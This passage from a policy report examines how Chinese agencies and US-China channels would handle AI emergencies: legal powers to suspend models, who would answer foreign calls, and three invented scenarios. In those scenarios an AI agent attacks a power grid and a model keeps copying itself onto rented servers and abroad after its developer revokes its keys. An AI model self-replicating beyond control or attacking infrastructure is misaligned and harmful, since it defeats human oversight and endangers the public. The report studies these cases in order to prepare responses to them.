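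The agencies were just as restrained with OpenClaw and Claude Code. Apart from keeping OpenClaw off government office computers, they relied on advice to users. Both cases involved modest danger, so they are weak evidence of what officials would do if hospitals were losing their records. They do suggest that the agencies start with warnings, and that nobody has yet publicly tried the stronger measures on a large AI model.

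### Whether approval rules would slow the response

For most of the measures, the approval rules should cause little delay. An agency can order a suspension under Article 21 or containment under Article 57 without another agency's approval. Article 60 requires State Council approval but does not specify a formal meeting, so the premier could probably approve a restriction by telephone.

The Emergency Response Law requires more paperwork. Under Article 72, a government that starts a response must specify its scope, level, expected duration and measures. No published plan sets levels for AI, so officials could lose an hour or two arguing over which other plan's levels to use. They would do better to start under the Cybersecurity Law and add the emergency powers later. This sequence fits Article 59 of the Cybersecurity Law, which refers emergencies caused by cyber incidents to the Emergency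 Response Law.

Officials' fear of making the wrong decision could cause longer delays. None of the three texts sets out how much evidence justifies switching off a model. Under Article 10 of the Emergency Response Law, officials must choose the available option that does the least harm to people's rights and interests. That favours disabling one feature over suspending a whole service, and a company could use it to argue against a suspension. Under Article 95, officials can face discipline for acting too late or for taking unlawful measures that harm people's life or health. An official deciding whether to suspend a model that hospitals rely on could worry about both.

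The final text of Article 95 softens this a little by requiring the bodies that discipline officials to consider the emergency's cause and consequences, how officials handled it and how far they were at fault. Neither earlier draft included that list. An official who acted quickly on limited but honest evidence now has a better defence.

A company that disobeys an emergency order must first correct its conduct, and faces a penalty only if the consequences are serious. If a company's failure to take precautions leads to a serious emergency, it can lose its licence and be fined up to 1 million yuan, which was the minimum fine in the law's first draft. A Chinese developer would worry much more about its standing with the leadership than about these penalties, so it would probably obey an order even if the legal basis were doubtful.

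The approval rule might matter only for the regional network restriction, because officials would request that restriction only after narrower steps had failed. By the time they persuaded the State Council to cut off a province, the model could already have sent a copy of itself outside the province.

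## Who would speak to foreign governments during an AI emergency

China would need another government's help to shut down a runaway model on a server abroad, and foreign officials would want China's help if a Chinese model attacked one of their hospitals. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but by early December neither country had publicly named the Chinese body that would answer it. An American call would most likely reach the team of Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's trade talks with Washington. A call from any other country would probably go to the foreign ministry. He's team and the ministry would both need help from the CAC and the company that built the model to explain what it was doing.

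### The Geneva talks of May 2024

The two countries held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sheehan gives the Chinese delegation in the order that China listed it:

- **Foreign ministry.** Its department for North American and Oceanian affairs led the delegation.
- **MOST.** The ministry had already represented China abroad on AI safety. In 2023 it sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister and former AI scientist, to Britain's AI Safety Summit.
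- **NDRC, CAC and MIIT.** All three sign China's main AI rules.
- **Central Foreign Affairs Commission.** This is the Party commission for foreign policy. China has traditionally left most diplomacy to state bodies, so its presence was a change.

The list has no police, intelligence or military body. That was reasonable for a first exchange of views. But in an emergency the Americans might first ask whether an attack was deliberate, and nobody in this delegation could have answered for the security services or the armed forces.

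The Geneva channel ended when the administration changed in Washington. The Asia Society blames this mainly on the channel's staffing, since generalist diplomats and National Security Council officials ran it without institutions that had technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. The criticism fits the American delegation better than the Chinese one, which diplomats also led but which included the CAC and the MIIT. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 the Asia Society still counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

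### From the Beijing summit to the incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed to a new government dialogue on AI at their Beijing summit in mid-May 2026. Beijing announced it as a formal outcome, but the Asia Society had found no matching statement from Washington when it published its analysis. The dialogue grew out of trade negotiations, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led for Trump. According to Sheehan, Liao Min, a Chinese vice minister of finance, reportedly helped Bessent set it up before the summit. Economic officials had taken over the AI talks, which diplomats had led at Geneva.

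The first exchange seems to have taken place that September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described candid and constructive discussions of AI during trade consultations. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported that He and Bessent co-chaired them.

Days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced the incident channel. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called it a "communication channel for AI-related incidents" and said that the next round of the dialogue would be in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House also promised a meeting by November, but called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said Xi had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi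 agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua kept "AI".

Bessent gave more detail about the channel on 10 November, describing it as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that he expected each side to send prompt warnings about incidents involving its own models. On that understanding, if the emergency began in a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would have to tell its main rival embarrassing news, and a duty officer would hardly do that without a leader's approval.

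Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and "who sits at each end". Chinese-language reports differ on the wording. Caixin wrote of "related incidents" (相关事件), while 聯合新聞網 put "major" before the emergency law's term for sudden events. A model that escaped without doing damage would probably count under the first wording but might not under the second.

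### Whether the November round took place

Xi and Trump discussed AI themselves when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, around a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. None of the written statements after the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

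By 4 December no public report had confirmed that the meeting of officials took place. 聯合新聞網 had given its date as 27 November and reported that the two sides were preparing it within their trade consultation mechanism. On 24 November Caixin still described it as due that month. The officials may have met quietly, or postponed the meeting until Trump and Xi saw each other again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The channel may therefore still be an agreement in principle, with nobody yet staffing it.

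There is also no official statement of which Chinese body runs the dialogue. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the "competent department" (主管部门), according to the financial news site 华尔街见闻. A ministry in charge of the dialogue would probably not have sent the reporter elsewhere. Ten days earlier another ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, had said that China was ready to keep communicating with the United States through the government dialogue on AI, Xinhua reported. The foreign ministry therefore seems to speak in public for a dialogue that another body runs.

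### He Lifeng, the foreign ministry, the NDRC and the CAC

| Candidate | Main strength on an emergency call | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| He Lifeng | Bessent knows him, and he sits on the Politburo | Works mainly on finance and trade |
| Foreign ministry's arms control department | Can deal with any government | Cannot direct the agencies that would act |
| NDRC | Knows AI policy across ministries | Has little technical knowledge of models |
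| CAC | Receives incident reports and oversees CNCERT | Has little experience with foreign officials |

Before the September talks, Sheehan had identified He Lifeng as Bessent's logical counterpart. The two men's existing relationship would make it easier to get a call answered at night. But it could also tie the emergency to negotiations over tariffs and chip exports, and an American official asking for help through a trade negotiator might wonder what Beijing would want in return.

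Within the foreign ministry, the Department of Arms Control coordinates AI policy, and its head is titled "coordinator for AI affairs". Sheehan thinks this department would lead the Chinese side if the ministry ran the dialogue, which he would consider an improvement on the Geneva talks. It would also be the natural contact for countries such as Britain or Singapore, because the incident channel covers only China and the United States. But the Asia Society says the ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the CAC, the NDRC, the MIIT, the police or the military. The ministry relies heavily on outside experts, such as those at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. In an emergency it could deliver a request to shut down a server abroad, but other agencies would have to supply the evidence.

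Sheehan prefers the NDRC to lead a broad conversation on AI policy because of its coordinating role at home and its ties to He. Those advantages matter much less when a foreign government wants to know what a particular model has done.

The CAC would be the best placed of the four to find out. Sheehan recommends it for talks on testing and standards, perhaps as head of a working group, but he doubts it would lead a whole delegation. It dealt extensively with American technology companies in the early 2010s, when they still hoped to enter the Chinese market, but as far as he knows it has little experience discussing technical or regulatory matters with foreign officials. CNCERT may find it easier to contact its foreign counterparts, since national computer emergency teams commonly exchange warnings about malicious software and suspicious addresses.

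Who represents China may also depend on who leads for the United States. China's foreign ministry led in 2024, when the White House and the State Department led on the American side, and He Lifeng took over when the Treasury did. These are only two cases, but they suggest that a contact built around Bessent and He could lapse when either man leaves office.

None of the four candidates speaks for the armed forces, which have their own contacts. Chinese and US defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November as a working group on crisis communications and prevention, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The group has no publicly known role in AI incidents, but it could be the better route if an AI agent broke into a military network.

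### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association seems an obvious body for foreign governments to contact, since it was created largely for foreign contact. The Biden administration was preparing to host the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, and foreign AI policy specialists told China that it would need an institute even to be considered for an invitation. According to Sheehan, Chinese researchers who cared about safety then pressed the government to create one. The government created an association instead, which first appeared in public at the Paris AI summit.

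The association's members include the Tsinghua institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT. Each keeps its own staff, equipment and superiors. The association does not test models itself, is not formally part of the government, and has no known power to demand a company's records or order a shutdown. The published reporting rules do not require anyone to tell it about an incident. If a foreign official called, the association could recommend a scientist, who would need a developer's cooperation to learn anything about the model.

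The American counterpart is a government agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models from the leading American companies under voluntary agreements and has no power over their release either. The Asia Society thinks this mismatch between an agency and a network could make it hard to designate technical counterparts, and hopes the dialogue will push China to concentrate its testing in fewer, stronger institutions. One member of the network, the Beijing academy, is already awkward for American officials to work with because it is on a US trade blacklist. CAISI's staff have also had little serious contact with China's safety researchers, so the two groups might first meet during an emergency.

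The association's scientists may matter more than the association itself. Andrew Yao, who helped convene it, has signed joint statements on AI dangers with Western researchers, and those personal ties could make a warning more credible. But a scientist who passed on details of a Chinese company's failure without permission would take a considerable personal risk.

### A technical answer within hours

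The Asia Society describes the gap between expertise and authority in terms of five functions: evaluating models, reviewing national security risks, weighing the effects on industry, conducting diplomacy and giving political approval. No single body in either country performs all five. Negotiators can bring the right people to the next meeting, but officials in an emergency might need most of them the same evening.

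If American investigators found an AI agent inside a hospital network, traced it to a Chinese company's servers and called He's office, they would have two urgent questions. The gap would affect each differently.

Foreign governments would first ask whether China was attacking them. An engineer could say that the agent had escaped during a test, but neither the engineer nor the CAC could speak for the MSS or the military. The answer would probably need approval from Xi, or from Cai on Xi's behalf. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, wrote in November that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack.

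The second question is how to stop the agent, and here authority helps less. The request might travel like this:

1. He's office passes it to the CAC, which may not have heard of the incident, because the company has four hours to report after noticing it.
2. The CAC asks the developer which accounts and keys the agent is using, and perhaps asks CAICT to check the answer.
3. Security officials decide how much to tell the Americans, since the same records could expose other customers or weaknesses in Chinese systems.
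4. He's office sends back a reply that its own staff may not fully understand, and the investigators ask a further question.

A leader could shorten this by putting the developer's engineers in direct contact with the investigators, with a security official listening. Chinese officials could arrange that quickly if Cai ordered it, but few would want to take responsibility for it without his order. If the company had published the model's weights, CAISI could also download and test the model without waiting for Beijing. Testing would help show what the model can do, but not what this particular agent had already done.

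On the American side, Bessent has a small staff and the Treasury has not traditionally been a major player in AI, so the channel might connect two economic officials who would both have to rely on others for answers. The Asia Society expects that a lasting arrangement, in which technical bodies talk to each other under political supervision, would take at least one to two years to set up.

Even with experts on both sides, the two governments could disagree about what to share. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it, but American officials can see this as an attempt to obtain American technology. If an American model escaped and copied itself onto Chinese servers, Chinese engineers would have good reasons to ask for technical details that American officials would be justifiably hesitant to share.

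## Who would lead in three different AI emergencies

The CAC would formally lead the response to an AI-run attack on a power grid. The National Health Commission would lead the response to an outbreak, even one that began with a chatbot's advice. If a developer can no longer stop its model, no published rule assigns a lead agency until the model damages someone's network, at which point the CAC has the best claim to lead.

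The three cases below are invented, and each covers the same points, from the first signal to the main weak spot. The label "rule" in brackets means that a published law or plan settles the step, "practice" means that the step follows what officials have done before, and "inference" means that it rests on neither.

### An AI-run attack on a provincial power grid

Suppose an AI agent enters the office network of a provincial grid company, reaches the control systems and cuts power to several cities. The grid's dispatchers, who balance supply and demand, would probably see power lines going out of service before any security team knew why (inference).

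The warning could come earlier. The rules on protecting power control systems require the company to keep the systems that run the grid in a separate zone from its management systems, so an intruder in the office network still has barriers to cross. The National Energy Administration's cybersecurity measures for the power industry, *电力行业网络安全管理办法*, require operators of critical power infrastructure to keep watch around the clock and connect their monitoring platforms to those of the regulator and the police. If the connections work as intended, officials could see the alarm almost as soon as the company does.

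The company must report to the police and the energy authorities within an hour (rule). Those recipients reflect a division of labour that the State Council set out in 2021. In DigiChina's *Critical Information Infrastructure Security Protection Regulations* (2021), an English translation of the rules, the main roles are:

- **The CAC** coordinates the whole field, including the sharing of information about threats and incidents.
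- **The MPS** guides and supervises the protection work. Each sector's regulator must file with it the criteria for deciding which systems are critical, and tell it which ones it has chosen.
- **The sector's regulator** protects its own industry. For electricity this is mainly the National Energy Administration, which the NDRC manages. It writes the sector's plan for cyber incidents, runs the warning system and guides companies through a response.
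- **The operator** has the primary responsibility for its own systems.

The CAC is therefore the formal lead for the cyber incident (rule), but it would command little of the response that night. The grid companies' dispatch centres have unified command over emergency work on the control systems in their areas (rule). The provincial leadership would normally command the wider response, and it may have a separate plan for the loss of power. Guangdong's plan for large-area blackouts provides for a provincial command with its own office and for city and county commands, and has chapters on scenarios for the power system, city services and daily life. At the national level, a 2018 action plan for the power industry cites an emergency plan for large blackouts.

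This arrangement could work well because the bodies have different jobs and none would need another's permission to begin. Dispatchers would isolate the damaged equipment while the province kept hospitals running on generators, and the CAC would warn other grid companies about the attacker's methods.

The MPS is the agency most likely to share the lead or contest it (inference). It would have a formal claim to lead if the attack looked like terrorism, and the police were already working on critical infrastructure protection before the 2021 regulations. DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Implementing the Cybersecurity Multi-Level Protection System* (2020) translates a police document on the subject that went to every central ministry and centrally owned company. The 2021 regulations forbid anyone to probe critical infrastructure for weaknesses without permission. If the agent strayed into the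 grid from a developer's safety test, the police would have a reason to investigate the developer even if nobody meant harm.

The most likely dispute is over what to do with the damaged machines. The energy administration's measures require a power company both to stop the harm from spreading and to preserve the scene, so a dispatcher who wanted to wipe a control server and a detective who wanted it left alone could both cite them. The MSS could have a third view if it suspected a foreign government was responsible.

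The central leadership would probably take over if the blackout spread to a neighbouring province, or if investigators suspected a foreign state (inference). Provinces share power lines, so a blackout could spread quickly. An attack that stayed inside one province and ended by morning might never need a national command.

The main weakness is that the grid gets AI expertise only on request. Under the 2021 regulations, the CAC, the MIIT and the MPS must promptly give technical help according to the sector regulator's needs. The energy regulator would first have to realise that it was dealing with an AI system, but dispatchers might mistake an AI-run attack for an unusually fast human one. It would then have to know which kind of specialist to ask for.

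Before the regulations existed, the legal scholar Chen Yuefeng (2018) argued in *关键信息基础设施保护的合作治理* that a government organized by rank and department has obvious limits in protecting critical infrastructure. He wanted unified leadership, deep coordination between agencies and close partnership with companies. The regulations provide some of that coordination. They also create a partnership with the companies that run the infrastructure, but in this case the government would also need the company that built the model. The CAC could identify that company from its register only if the attacker had used a public service, not a private copy of an open-weight model.

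### A model that its developer cannot stop

Suppose a company in Hangzhou is testing an AI agent before release. One Saturday its engineers cancel the agent's access keys, but copies keep starting on rented machines in Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. The engineers also find a record of a large transfer to a server in Singapore. Nobody has reported any damage.

The first warning would come from the engineers, or from a cloud company that noticed a sharp rise in a customer's use (inference). Zhejiang's cyberspace office would probably be the first agency to hear (inference). The four-hour deadline applies only to an incident that has harmed a network, so the managers could wait until Monday without clearly breaking it.

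Officials who did hear would have a stronger duty to pass the news on. The National Plan, as printed in Zhengzhou Daily, requires immediate reporting of any event that could grow into a major emergency, regardless of the grading standards (rule). A duty officer in Hangzhou could call Beijing that evening under this provision, even though the event met none of the CAC's thresholds. The officer would still have to judge that the event could become a major emergency, and the Plan gives no criteria for judging this when the event involves an AI model.

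Whether any agency formally leads depends on how the agent's copies got onto the machines. If the agent stole accounts or exploited a flaw, it caused a cybersecurity incident, and the CAC leads (rule). If it rented the machines with the developer's own account and money, no network has suffered harm, and the CAC would have to argue that the case resembles a cyber incident closely enough for it to lead (inference). Leaders would probably agree, since no other agency has a better argument, but the CAC would have to make its case while the copies were spreading.

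The central government would probably take command because there are copies in three provinces and abroad (inference), but it is less clear which agency would lead. Several agencies would have reasons to join the CAC or compete with it (inference). The MIIT would bring in the cloud and telecoms companies, the MPS would secure the evidence, and the NDRC could cite its role in coordinating AI policy. The foreign ministry would also be involved because of the server in Singapore, where the incident channel with Washington would not help. The CAC would probably call the first meeting, mainly because it already has duty officers and the company's phone numbers.

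The centre would probably take over earlier in this case than in the other two, possibly within a day (inference). It would step in once a senior leader, most likely Cai Qi, accepted that the developer had lost control. If the leaders then reused the two-level structure of January 2020 (practice), the CAC would probably staff the joint mechanism, since no other body has a comparable emergency office.

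The command would also need independent advice. The National Plan tells commands at every level to keep a pool of specialists from which to form expert groups (rule). Obvious candidates include the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Hongjiang and the policy scholar Xue Lan. Zhang and colleagues note that all three signed a September 2024 statement urging governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness. These experts could help the leaders decide whether to believe the developer, but the command would need the developer's own engineers to find the copies.

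The main weakness is that no agency is clearly required to start the response (inference). The rule for ending a response may make officials more reluctant to start one. Under the National Plan, whoever starts an emergency response also ends it, once the danger is under control and gone (rule). After a flood, officials can see that the water has fallen. An agency that started a response to a runaway model would eventually have to certify that no copy was still running, including on foreign servers it could not inspect. An official could avoid that problem by treating the event as the developer's technical fault for as long as possible.

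### An outbreak from a pathogen made with AI help

Suppose eleven people in two neighbouring cities fall ill with a severe pneumonia that their doctors cannot identify. Three weeks later, police learn that a man used a chatbot to help produce the virus.

Doctors would see the first signal, as they did in Wuhan (practice). The Public Health Emergency Response Law, in force since November 2025, gives hospitals and on-duty staff two hours to report an actual or potential emergency through a national online system (rule), according to Xinhua's *China adopts new law to enhance public health emergency response capacity* (2025). The law expressly covers group illness of unknown cause, so doctors do not need a diagnosis before reporting.

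After a report, the local disease control centre investigates. If it confirms a possible emergency, it tells the health authorities at its own level and the disease control centre above it. The health authorities must then simultaneously inform their own government, the national health commission and the national disease control agency (rule). The law forbids interfering with reports and protects people whose honest report turns out to be a false alarm.

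These provisions seem to respond to Wuhan, where local officials decided which cases counted. The local centre still checks a report before sending it upward, so a cautious director could delay it. But a hospital's report would now leave an electronic record, and officials who suppressed it would risk punishment. Engineers who find something odd about a model would benefit from similar protection.

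The National Health Commission is the formal lead under the 2025 law, which makes it responsible for organising and coordinating the national response to major epidemics and for other public health emergencies. The county government normally acts first, but because this outbreak spans two cities, the government above both would take charge, or the governments above each would do so jointly. The State Council can also set up a national command.

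China has a second structure for biological dangers, with no counterpart for AI. The *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) gives the top decisions on biosecurity to the national security commission, which must set up a National Biosecurity Work Coordination Mechanism. The mechanism has an office for daily work, an expert committee and a shared information platform. After an unexplained biological incident, it organises the investigation, traces the source and identifies the type of event (rule).

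The law names the mechanism's members as the departments for health, agriculture, science and technology, and foreign affairs, together with military bodies. It does not name the police, the CAC or the MIIT, which would know the most about a suspect or a chatbot. The law allows other departments to take part, and the mechanism's office could invite them. The legislature amended the law in April 2024, according to NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, so the current membership may differ from the list in the 2020 text.

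The health commission's lead would come into question once investigators suspected a deliberate release. *Emerging Biosecurity Landscape in China* (2026), a report from the Asia Centre for Health Security, says that several laws can apply to one biological event, and that a suspected deliberate threat brings in the MPS and the MSS. The report treats this overlap as a source of flexibility. The overlap also means that the health commission and the MPS could each cite a published text that gives it the lead, because the National Plan assigns terrorism to the MPS.

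The Biosecurity Law's chapter on bioterrorism assigns monitoring, rescue and decontamination to "relevant departments" and provincial governments without naming a lead. In practice the health commission would probably keep control of patients and disease control measures while the police ran the investigation (inference). They could clash over publicity, since doctors would want to warn people about symptoms and detectives might not want the suspect to know what they had found.

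The military would be involved from early on, because the health commission must promptly pass reports of an emergency to the Central Military Commission's health department (rule). At its first meeting, a national expert committee on disease control elected Liang Wannian of Tsinghua University as chair and Chen Wei of the Academy of Military Medical Sciences as one of two vice-chairs (China CDC, 2026). The leaders would therefore have a recognised group of scientists to consult from the first day, which they would lack if a model escaped.

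The centre would probably take over when the disease reached a second province or the release began to look deliberate (inference). The precedent is the leading group of January 2020 (practice). The joint mechanism that worked under that group is apparently still active, since GMT8 Press' *The State Council's joint prevention and control mechanism deploys key infectious disease* (2025) reported that the mechanism had issued a notice on autumn and winter diseases. The leaders could therefore reuse it for the daily work. If they suspected an attack, they might also use the biosecurity mechanism, which reports to the national security commission. Nothing published explains how the two mechanisms would divide the work.

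The main weakness is in connecting the disease to the AI model. The 2025 law lists eight kinds of department for shared monitoring of health threats, including customs, agriculture and immigration. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't include the police or any AI regulator. Investigators may also be slow to suspect a deliberate release. The Asia Centre's report rates Chinese concern about deliberate misuse as low to moderate, the lowest of the six categories it compares, citing the issue's limited place in national strategy.

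This delay would matter even if doctors contained the outbreak, because the chatbot could give another person the same help until somebody told the CAC. Disease investigators have the power to question people and copy relevant records, possibly including a company's logs, but they would have to know that a chatbot was involved. Police searching the suspect's phone would be more likely to find out. The Biosecurity Law's ban on helping others to acquire biological weapons "in any way" would also give the police a reason to question the developer, although it would be hard to argue that unknowing help counts as assistance.

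### When the cause is unknown in the first hours

Officials may begin any of these responses without knowing that AI is involved. The effect on the lead differs greatly among the three.

The lead agency would hardly change in the outbreak, because the health rules apply even when the cause is unknown. The Infectious Diseases Law, revised in April 2025, covers sudden infectious diseases of unknown cause, as do the national disease control agency's early-warning measures, which Huanqiu published. The health commission would lead from the first report, and the police would join when there was something to investigate.

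In a grid emergency, responders would probably suspect a fault or the weather first. The dispatchers, the province and the energy regulator would treat it as a blackout, and the CAC would come in when someone suspected the control systems. The CAC's definition of a cyber incident includes software and hardware faults, so the company would not have to prove an attack before reporting. The CAC should therefore be involved quickly, as long as the company's engineers checked the computers as well as the power lines.

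In the runaway model emergency, officials would have a clearer chain of command if they knew less about the danger. Suppose the developer has noticed nothing, and a logistics company in Guizhou finds an intruder on its servers. That is a cybersecurity incident, so the CAC would clearly lead, and the police could open a criminal case. If the developer had instead reported a runaway model that had not yet damaged anything, it would be unclear which agency should lead.

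A security team that believed it had found an ordinary criminal would clean the servers, change the passwords and close the case. This might destroy the evidence that a model had been there, and the team would have no reason to look for copies of the model in other provinces. The CAC would be best placed to notice that several small intrusions had the same source, because it receives reports from different provinces.

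The lead might have to change once the real cause became known. The National Plan does not describe how one agency hands a response over to another. The first agency would probably continue the work it had started while others joined it (inference), until the leadership created a command above them all.

| Step | Attack on the grid | Model beyond its developer's control | Outbreak from a pathogen made with AI help |
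|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | Dispatchers see lines fail (inference) | Engineers or a cloud company find copies (inference) | Doctors see an illness they cannot identify (practice) |
| First agency to hear | Police and energy authorities, within 1 hour (rule) | Provincial cyberspace office (inference) | Local disease control centre, after a hospital report within 2 hours (rule) |
| Formal lead | CAC for the cyber incident; usually the province for the wider response (rule) | CAC if the model has harmed a network (rule); otherwise none | National Health Commission (rule) |
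| Agencies that would share or contest the lead | MPS, National Energy Administration, MSS (inference) | MIIT, NDRC, MPS, foreign ministry (inference) | MPS, MSS, the military (inference) |
| Likely takeover by the centre | Blackout crosses a provincial border, or a foreign state is suspected (inference) | Possibly within a day, once a senior leader believes the developer (inference) | Second province affected, or signs of a deliberate release (inference) |
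| Main weak spot | AI specialists come only when the energy regulator asks (inference) | No agency clearly has to open the response (inference) | AI regulators may not hear that a chatbot was involved (inference) |
| Lead while the cause is unknown | Province and energy regulator, then the CAC (inference) | CAC, if a victim reports an ordinary intrusion (rule) | National Health Commission, unchanged (rule) |
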